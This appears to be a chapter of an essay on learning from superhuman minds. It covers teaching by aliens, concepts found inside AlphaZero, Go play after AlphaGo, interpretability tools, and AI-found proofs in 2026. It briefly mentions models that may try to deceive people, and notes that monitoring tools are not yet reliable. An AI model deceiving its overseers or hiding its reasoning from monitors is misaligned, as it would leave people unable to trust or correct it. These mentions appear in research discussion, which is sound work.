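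A conversation also lets the teacher catch mistakes before they spread. Suppose a course has 100 steps, each step depends on the one before, and a student has a 95 per cent chance of understanding each. If she only receives a message, her chance of understanding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If a teacher tests her after every step and repeats the ones she missed, she will finish after about 105 lessons on average. Sending every lesson three times without testing her would take 300 lessons and raise her chance to almost 99 per cent, but only if each repetition gave her a fresh 95 per cent chance. Someone who has misread the signal for "is greater than" will probably misread it again, so it would be better to explain each step in three different ways.

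Aliens might have to teach us by broadcasting, without waiting for our replies. If they lived 100 light years away, each question and answer would take 200 years, and testing a student on 100 steps, one at a time, would take 20,000 years. They could avoid the delay by sending a program that answered our questions here, but we would first have to understand enough of their message to run the program and to decide whether running it was safe.

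### Whether aliens would share any of our concepts

Freudenthal's message is useless to anyone who doesn't recognise numbers. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Why Intelligent Aliens Will Be Intelligible* (1985) that any intelligence would recognise them. Every mind has limited time, space and materials, so it needs economical ideas, and Minsky thought that the simplest useful ideas have no close alternatives. He and Daniel Bobrow had once run thousands of the simplest Turing machines. Most of them stopped or began repeating themselves, but a few counted. Minsky concluded that any mind searching among simple ideas would find arithmetic long before it found a slightly different alternative. The experiment is suggestive, but it ranks ideas by how simple they are for a machine that a human mathematician designed.

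Aliens who shared our arithmetic would not necessarily share our science. In the same collection of essays, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that the questions scientists ask depend on their bodies, surroundings and needs as well as on nature. Intelligent porpoises might know a great deal about the flow of water and nothing about crystals. Creatures like moles might never think of astronomy, and a species that never came across lightning or magnetic stones might have no reason to study electromagnetism. Rescher's argument is compatible with Minsky's if Minsky is right only about the first few ideas. It also gives a reason to expect that aliens would know things we don't, without implying that we couldn't learn them. Intelligent porpoises that had never wondered about crystals could presumably still be taught about them.

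The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes little sense to suggest that an alien's concepts could be impossible to translate into ours. We can have reason to think a creature is speaking only if we can interpret some of what it says, and we can identify a disagreement only against a background of agreement. For example, ketches and yawls are similar two-masted boats. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", we may think he has misjudged the position of a mast or uses the word differently. We can consider both explanations only because we assume he sees much the same boat and shares most of our beliefs about it.

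Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in 1986 by imagining a community of people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. A philosopher among them could use Davidson's argument to show that nobody has concepts the community could not understand, and would be wrong, because ordinary adults understand relativity. Nagel's objection seems right, since some of an alien's concepts might have no translation even if others did. We might also recognise an alien as intelligent from its spacecraft before we had translated a word. But Davidson's argument does imply that if we can tell an alien is trying to explain something to us, we already understand part of what it is doing, and the lessons can start from there.

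In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram thinks alien intelligence already surrounds us. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple, including the weather, performs computations as sophisticated as those in a human brain. He believes that translation between any two such systems is possible in principle, but that some are too different for us to manage it in practice. The idea of excitement might carry over to a dog, but it is unclear what it would mean for a storm. Wolfram regards science as a way of bridging such gaps, as when mathematics described the planets' movements in terms people could follow.

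The principle is a conjecture, and most people would hesitate to call a storm intelligent when nothing suggests that it has aims or understands anything. Still, the comparison shows that two systems can have equal computing power but no concepts in common. It also shows how much a willing teacher would help. Meteorologists have to work out everything about a storm themselves, whereas an alien could study us and adapt its explanations.

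### What each side could gain

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Michael Nielsen* (2026), Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, explains why he expects alien science and technology to differ from ours. He considers counting a natural idea for any intelligence, but is less sure about our way of writing numbers, and wonders whether we have missed a simple, much better system. He compares discovery to exploring a tree whose branches keep dividing. Knowing the basic laws still leaves much to discover. Turing and others worked out the basic theory of computation in the 1930s, but nobody noticed for decades that it made public-key cryptography possible, which lets strangers exchange secrets without agreeing on a key beforehand. Physicists likewise keep adding to the list of phases of matter, which once had three or four entries.

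Nielsen suspects that most of the tree will never be explored by anyone. Two civilisations could therefore know the same physics but have followed different branches, perhaps because one relied mainly on sight and the other on hearing. He calls this speculation. If he is right, a less advanced civilisation might have something to teach a more advanced one, and both could gain a great deal from exchanging ideas. Patel adds that information is a good thing to trade because it takes many resources to produce but few to send and check.

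Nielsen also imagines a "GitHub for aliens", named after the website where programmers share code. We are given all of an alien civilisation's software and spend ages working out the many new ideas in it. Biologists are in a similar position with proteins. They know of hundreds of millions, and after tens of thousands of papers on haemoglobin and similar proteins, they still do not fully understand them. But they have learned a lot that is useful, as the history of insulin shows. Unlike a library of software, a teacher could say which ideas matter and what to learn first.

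The Dwarkesh Podcast interview also gives reasons why such an exchange might not happen. An idea may be useless to a civilisation that lacks the factories and skills to apply it. People do not trade with chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees can do interesting things. Nielsen observes that groups with far more power than their neighbours often try to dominate them instead of trading with them, so a much more advanced mind would have to want to teach us.

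### A teacher that learned from human writing

An AI trained on human writing starts with most of what Freudenthal's message was meant to establish. It knows our languages, has read our textbooks and can answer a question in seconds. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should use these advantages to teach people what the models know. During a conversation, the model would track what a person understands and where she is confused, then set tasks slightly beyond what she could do alone. The proposal depends on the model's cooperation, and the paper recommends other methods for models that may be trying to deceive people.

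A shared language can also hide a difference in concepts. When an AI writes fluent English, it is easy to assume that it means exactly what we do by "good", though we wouldn't assume that of an alien's first word for it. In this respect an AI can be harder to learn from than an alien, because students may not notice that they have misunderstood. Kim and colleagues describe research that gives a model's own notion of a good answer a new name, so that people can discuss it without confusing it with theirs.

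A test can reveal such misunderstandings. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard proposed by the computer scientist Donald Michie. A weak learning machine gets better with data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in a form that people can read. An ultra-strong one makes people better at the task than they would have become by studying the examples themselves. To measure this, researchers give one group the examples and another the machine's explanation, then test both on new cases. If the second group averages 80 per cent and the first 65, the explanation raised the average score by 15 percentage points.

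Machines had already passed this test in simple cases, including one in which explanations helped people rediscover an efficient way of sorting a list. Those explanations relied on templates that experts had written by hand. Ai and colleagues tried to automate this work by having language models explain a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The strategy, which also finds the cut-off among the ropes, is to choose the test that comes closest to halving the possibilities. Some participants taught themselves, some read the AI explanations and some read short explanations by an expert. All of them then chose the first test to make in each of 15 problems involving circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through an ordered list.

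The AI explanations gave people no advantage over teaching themselves, while the short expert explanations helped people who started with better scores. Yet three language models had rated the AI explanations above hand-written templates, though two of the three had also written some of the AI explanations. Ai and colleagues suspect that the AI explanations were too complicated for the task, since earlier studies had found that an explanation can do harm if following it takes more effort than solving the problem.

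This exploratory study used models from early 2025, and its participants read a fixed text and could not ask questions, so it is weak evidence of how well a current AI could teach in conversation. The same method could test any teacher, though. If people who had taken an alien's physics course predicted the results of new experiments no better than people who had not, the course would have failed, even if its students had found it clear.

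## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

The AI explanations in the circuit experiment gave people no advantage, but experts could already teach the strategy those explanations described. Chess and Go are a harder test, because programs now play both games far better than anyone alive. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while the program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Elo ratings predict results from the gap between two players' ratings, and with a gap that size the human should win about one game in 1,600.

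A program's lead over people may come from computing power, from knowledge that people lack, or from better ways of using knowledge they already have. People cannot learn to examine thousands of positions a second. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for the other two sources in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. It cannot explain its moves in words, so the researchers had to find its reasons another way.

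### Finding ideas inside AlphaZero

People had some reason to hope they would understand what turned up. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found counterparts of many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. This fits Minsky's argument that different minds will arrive at the same simple ideas, at least when they face the same problem.

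The overlap between human concepts and a network's may be weaker in its deeper layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network that plays at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength.

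Schut and colleagues also concentrated on late layers. Each layer turns a chess position into a list of numbers, 16,384 in one of the layers they used. They treated a concept as a set of weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and several that it rejected, then searched by computer for the simplest weights that gave the preferred line a higher score at every move.

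Suppose the network used only three numbers. After the first move they are 5, 2 and 7 in the preferred line and 3, 2 and 8 in a rejected one. After the second move they are 6, 1 and 3 in the preferred line and 4, 3 and 1 in the other. Only the first number is higher in the preferred line both times, so the simplest score puts all its weight on that number. The method finds this weighting but doesn't show what the number tracks, which might be how active White's pieces are or something nobody has a name for.

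It also produces many candidates that are useless for teaching, such as ideas people already have and ideas that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove these.

They first tried to teach each concept to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, it played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play, so programs, too, can learn far faster from teaching than from discovery. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

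The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and compared the internal patterns each set produced. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both filters.

A concept that passes the novelty filter is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games, but a person may still have thought of it. The teaching filter favours ideas that are easy to teach, at least to a similar program. We therefore cannot infer from the study what share of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn.

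### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles, each with AlphaZero's move as the solution, and gave them to four grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. The players first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

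| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16, or 44 per cent.)

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on puzzles about a concept that involves exploiting small weaknesses for long-term ends. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero took two moves to get the bishop there, first putting it where a black pawn could chase it away. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White then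 stands better, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced. In another puzzle on the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice right in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called this useful but "not natural".

Strong players already know every element of these plans, such as provoking a pawn move or sacrificing a queen. The plans are new because they combine these elements in unfamiliar ways and break rules of thumb about guarding the king and keeping valuable pieces. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one of their examples, Black's king looks weak and most players would attack it, but the only way to keep the advantage is to retreat the queen and regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters who missed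 such moves probably did so because their habits kept them from looking in the right place, not because they lacked a concept in McGinn's sense.

The grandmaster also improved without anyone being able to say what the idea was. Schut and colleagues admit that they do not know exactly what the two puzzles have in common. In terms of the four degrees of taking up a finding, the grandmaster had begun to extend the idea without an explanation to follow, much as a child can use a word correctly before she can define it.

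Scores stayed the same on three of the 13 concepts and fell on two. Only one player studied each concept, for a fixed amount of time, and was then tested on about four new puzzles. A score that didn't rise might mean that the concept is hard for people, but the new puzzles might also have been harder, or the player might have been overthinking.

The successes are uncertain too. Schut and colleagues calculate that the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept is statistically significant, but a cruder test is less decisive. Scores changed on ten concepts and rose on eight of them. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten would rise about one time in 18. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two stages at random, but with so few puzzles, one set could still have been easier by chance. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

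A bigger problem is that the study had no control group. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the players may have learned only that the answer was likely to be strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that top players look for unobvious moves anyway. The student program was properly compared with another copy trained on random positions. Researchers could do the same with people by having half the players study AlphaZero's lines from random positions. Schut and colleagues also did not retest the players months later or examine whether they used the ideas in their own games.

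### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a far larger sample. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose its most famous move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022). Within about a year, professionals could study with other superhuman programs.

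In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance and the human's gives 49 per cent, the human's move loses three percentage points and scores 97 out of 100.

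The average score barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Most moves improved by about 0.6 points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so these gains add roughly 18 percentage points to the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that made the sequence different from every earlier game in the records. After 2016, players tended to make this move earlier, and it was a better move. Before then, these new moves had scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, but afterwards the difference was only 0.1 points.

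Professionals might have achieved all this by memorising what the programs play. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They left out the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before, so there is no known position to memorise, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved as well.
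- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These had also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it hard to believe that professionals only memorised moves, but they may still have copied a good deal. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be its second choice, or another program's first. Go players also learn standard sequences for a single corner, which can appear even when the whole-board position is new. So some of the improvement after move 20 could come from memorised patterns that players have learned to use in the right places, which takes judgement, but less than working out good moves afresh.

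The timing suggests that the programs caused the improvement, and a natural experiment supports this. According to *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life may have held the soldiers back in other ways, but both groups were at least from the same generation.

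The review also describes work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of play began to rise after a strong free program appeared in early 2017. It rose by about two percentage points before levelling off less than two years later. Younger players gained much more than older ones. The programs were still far ahead when the gains stopped, so professionals seem to have quickly learned what they could use and left the rest, some of which is presumably calculation that no person could match.

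### Whether the new ideas last

A more advanced intelligence would change human knowledge more deeply if people passed its ideas on to one another. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that this may be happening in Go. They cite research on 300 years of human games, which found that players' moves had slowly been getting closer to those of a program like AlphaGo Zero long before anyone could consult one. The agreement rose steeply from 2017, when the public got access to such a program.

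Beheim's study of 118,348 Go games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, seems at first to show that the influence of Go programs is fading. The mix of opening moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the rate of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas young professionals such as Go Seigen had invented many in the early 1930s.

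However, Beheim's measure compares each year with the one before, so a return to normal means that openings had stopped changing quickly. Players could have kept everything they had adopted. Beheim also measured only the start of the game, mainly the first two moves. Players have opened with just 256 different pairs of moves, and eight pairs account for 90 per cent of games. Moves three to five showed a similar spike and return to normal. Shin and colleagues found improvement as late as move 50, so the two studies are compatible. Professionals apparently kept most of their old ways of starting and learned to play better from there.

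In a laboratory experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues put an algorithm into chains of people who each passed their solution to a planning task on to the next person. The person straight after the algorithm did better, but people further down the chain soon lost the gain, apparently because their own biases led them back to weaker solutions. In 2025, however, Brinkmann, Maxime Derex (who ran the wheel experiment) and others found that people did preserve a machine's strategy when they would seldom have found it themselves, could learn it and could see that it worked better.

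Go professionals meet all three conditions for at least some of the programs' ideas. Unlike the people in these chains, they can also consult the program again whenever they forget. Their records show how much people can learn from a superhuman teacher that is always available, but we can't infer much from them about what the next generation would know if the programs disappeared.

### Reading knowledge out of models that do not explain themselves

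The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero only because researchers looked inside it. Interpretability research, which studies the internal activity of neural networks to find out how they work, could help people learn from any AI that cannot or will not explain what it has found.

Progress in interpreting AI models has been uneven. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to break its models into understandable parts and describe how these work together. A complete account proved difficult. By December 2026 the team was concentrating on safety research that could produce benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, as Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

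Translating a model's internal activity into words has gone better. A language model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Ottawa may answer "the Canadian dollar" without writing that the country is Canada, although it has to work that out on the way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool for reading out unstated steps like this one. The original version averaged measurements from many places in a text, some of them very noisy. The improved version groups similar patterns of activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings, and it finds the hidden steps more reliably. Anthropic monitors its models with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence against bad behaviour.

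The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what such a model writes while working might do little to help a scientist understand how it reached a result.

Some parts of a network may also be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire, which found that most neurons (a network's smallest units) respond in one kind of context and for one reason. Goodfire could also generate descriptions that predicted when neurons would respond. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether this holds for their private models. Even if it does, a list of what each neuron does may be far too long to learn from, and it would not by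 itself explain how the neurons together produce a discovery.

Readings in words also may not convey new ideas. They can name Canada because people already have a word for it. If a model had formed a concept that no person has, the tool could presumably offer only the nearest existing words, and a reader might mistake these for a confused version of a familiar idea. Schut and colleagues similarly argue that any description of a new chess concept is bound to sound like an old one. They avoided the problem by teaching with examples instead of words.

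The researchers suggest their approach could be used on other systems, but they had advantages that would be hard to reproduce. AlphaZero's search supplied a preferred line and several rejected ones for every position, centuries of recorded games showed what people already knew, and the program's superhuman strength gave them good reason to treat its moves as correct. A psychiatrist who wanted to extract a language model's unstated ideas about the causes of depression would have plenty of human writing to compare them with, but no comparable way to tell which of the model's lines of thought were worth learning.

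## What mathematicians have learned from AI proofs

In mathematics, unlike psychiatry, people can check whether an AI's result is correct before anyone understands it. Four results from 2026 show how much longer understanding can take. People could explain the first within days, but experts were still trying to understand the last in December.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication.

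Different inputs to such a map can give the same output. Squaring, for example, turns both 3 and −3 into 9. Someone who knows that the input was close to 3 can still tell that it was 3. Such a hint doesn't help near zero, because 0.01 and −0.01 are close together and have the same square. The conjecture was that if such a hint is enough everywhere, no two inputs give the same output.

The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z. If u stands for 1 + xy, its outputs are:

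- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is zero wherever a hint fails, is −2 everywhere, so a hint would always be enough to tell the inputs apart.

These sums settle the matter but don't explain why such a formula should exist. The determinant could have had more than 1,300 nonconstant terms, but they all cancel. Tao set out to make this less mysterious in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, posted on his blog, What's new, on 21 July 2026. He used simpler tools to rewrite a geometric explanation that other mathematicians had already found.

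His version starts with multiplication. The cubic x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 equals (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), so there are three ways to write it as a linear factor times a quadratic one:

- (x − 1) times (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) times (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) times (x² − 3x + 2)

Three different pairs give the same product, but someone who knows that the linear factor was roughly x − 1 can tell which pair it was. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is therefore almost a counterexample. It falls short because a pair has five coefficients and its product has four, while a counterexample needs as many outputs as inputs. Tao imposes two conditions that leave three of each. The pairs that meet these conditions form a complicated-looking surface, but three freely chosen numbers can describe every point on it. Tao confirms this by calculation but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric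 explanation" for it. A reader of his post can follow every step, including this one, and understand nearly all of the argument.

### Two thirds of the zeros

The other three results concern the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, the function's value is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which comes to about 1.645 when s is 2. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. The function equals zero at infinitely many of these points. Some of these zeros are easy to find and give us little information. The rest all have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that it is always exactly 1/2, which would put all of these zeros on one line, called the critical line.

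The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on such errors. Roughly, it means that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number we count up to, which for a million is 1,000.

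In August, Anthropic announced a result about how many zeros are on the line. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how it came about. An employee who had never trained as a mathematician told a version of Claude that the company had not yet released to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, and let the model make all the mathematical choices. It did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that more than 66 per cent of the zeros are on the line. The best earlier figure, from 2020, was about 42 per cent. (Since there are infinitely many zeros, these percentages describe the long-run share as mathematicians count further and further up the line.)

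Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words. At ten words a line and one line a minute, reading it all would take one person about 19 years of full-time work. Nobody had to, because mathematicians condensed the argument, reviewers checked particular places for gaps, and Lean then confirmed the proof. Most of the text was presumably about ideas that failed, which readers of the proof can skip.

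Within about two months, mathematicians had confirmed the result and begun to extend it. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a write-up from Levent Alpöge and R. Furman in August, a new proof by a different method from Lamzouri in September, and an improvement to 67.35 per cent from Knausgård in October.

At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. Three months later, the hypothesis had a proof. The August result still matters because it also shows that those zeros are simple, meaning that none is repeated. The Riemann hypothesis only describes where the zeros are.

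### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. One of the 722 proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

Mathematicians had known since 1896 that no zero has a real part of exactly 1, but they could not rule out zeros whose real parts came ever closer to 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that the real parts all stay at least some fixed distance below 1. If none were above 0.9, the error in predicting the number of primes up to 10¹⁰⁰ would be at most around 10⁹⁰, which is tiny compared with the total of about 4 × 10⁹⁷. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to around 10⁵⁰.

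Thirteen days after the release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had worked through the proof. One of them, Maksym Radziwiłł, said most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof connected old concepts in ways nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new ones. Another expert, Alexander Dunn, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

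Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof, so they had much less to learn than most mathematicians would. Two weeks is therefore probably close to the least time anyone would have needed to understand it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation to a larger family of functions. He released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. At 120,000 lines a year, one person would need 145 years to read it, nearly three 50-year working lives.

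The note did not contain the proof. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works with AI and Lean, writes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post a huge document nobody could read.

Checking the proof took about a day. Dozens of people rebuilt it on their own computers. Andrew Sutherland, who edits a number theory journal, compiled all 175,187 files and listed the axioms they relied on. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Programmers have formally proved that two of these checkers cannot accept a false proof. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, mathlib, certified the result.

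They also had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, written years earlier, had nearly contained a serious flaw. The zeta function has no value when s is 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the library gave it one that nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, the hypothesis as written would have been false for a trivial reason. Two mathematicians showed that it is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

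Sutherland also linked the theorem to statements that do not mention zeros. One of them, by Guy Robin, is that the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. The rule fails for 5,040, because its divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237. Robin proved in the 1980s that the rule holds for every larger number if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Someone who has never heard of complex numbers can therefore understand what Alpöge and Claude established, and test it on a few examples, without knowing why it is true.

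On 25 November, five days after the original proof, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code. Six checkers had accepted it by the next day. It was about 150 times shorter, so the reader who would have needed 145 years for the original could finish it in just over 11 months. By comparison, Abel's proof about fifth-degree equations was about 80 times shorter than Ruffini's and came 25 years later. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), which compares three versions of the code, quotes credits showing that the rewrite's author, Sernau, also worked with Claude.

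### The search for a readable version

The general plan of the proof is not hard to describe. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online guide, divides it into three steps:

1. The proof puts a ceiling on certain weighted counts of primes, measured against their expected values. The ceiling is only slightly higher than the square root of the number people are counting up to, and it holds throughout enormous ranges of numbers.
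2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the counts through this ceiling, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If there were a zero on the left, it would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

Steps 2 and 3 use methods that number theorists know well, and nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. Step 1 depends partly on theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades, but this proof applies a chain of about √x of them, where x is the upper limit of the count. When x is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length.

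Early attempts to explain the proof succeeded only up to this step. Michael Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide within days, but it reduces the central estimate to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation of the hypothesis, but it also left out the proof of the key arithmetic bound. Both explain why the theorem would follow from the bound, but not why the bound holds.

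Liu's *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) offers to fill the gap. It follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. The paper is more than 550 pages long and appeared in November, at most five days after the rewrite it follows. At 40 lines a page and a line a minute, reading it would take about nine weeks of full-time work, so no one reading alone at that pace could have finished by early December. Unlike with the Lean versions, no proof checker has verified it.

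Three days after the certification, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration whose aims would include producing a readable proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk about the proof.

Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been working on the problem, for more than a decade, and that week he released a 940-page manuscript sooner than he had intended. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported on 25 November that the manuscript takes a different approach and that, by Masullo's own account, it is far from ready and has a number of problems. Masullo could presumably explain each part of his argument but could not yet show that it worked, while the reverse was true of Alpöge.

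### Length or unfamiliar concepts

| Result | How people confirmed it | How soon people could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | A short calculation | Within days, apart from one step |
| Two thirds of the zeros | Expert readers, then Lean | While they were confirming it |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Expert readers | Within two weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis | Several proof checkers, in a day | In outline within days; the hardest step was still in progress in early December |

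AI systems probably found these results at least as quickly. Claude and Alpöge assembled the pieces of the Riemann proof in about six weeks. The best-documented case is OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand agents worked on it for 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

The Riemann proof is by far the longest of the four and has taken the longest to explain. But people have less to learn than the size of the Lean version suggests. In September, Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that, as Fukui notes, ran to more than 13 million lines. The two papers in which people first proved the theorem fit into a single issue of a journal because they could cite earlier work, whereas Claude had to prove whatever Lean's library lacked. Much of the Riemann code probably also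 covers mathematics that specialists already know.

So far, AI proofs show little sign of using concepts that people cannot form. Tao explained the Jacobian counterexample mainly by multiplying polynomials. Experts recognised the ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, and if Liu's paper is correct, existing mathematics is enough for the Riemann hypothesis as well. But few people seem to know all of that mathematics. The proof combines theta lifts with several other advanced subjects, and few number theorists have mastered more than one or two of them. Jones found the same burden of knowledge among inventors, and a team can share it.

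All of these systems learned from human mathematics, so they use human concepts, as expected. An alien's proof might use different ones. Even familiar ideas can be hard to follow if they are arranged in an unfamiliar way.

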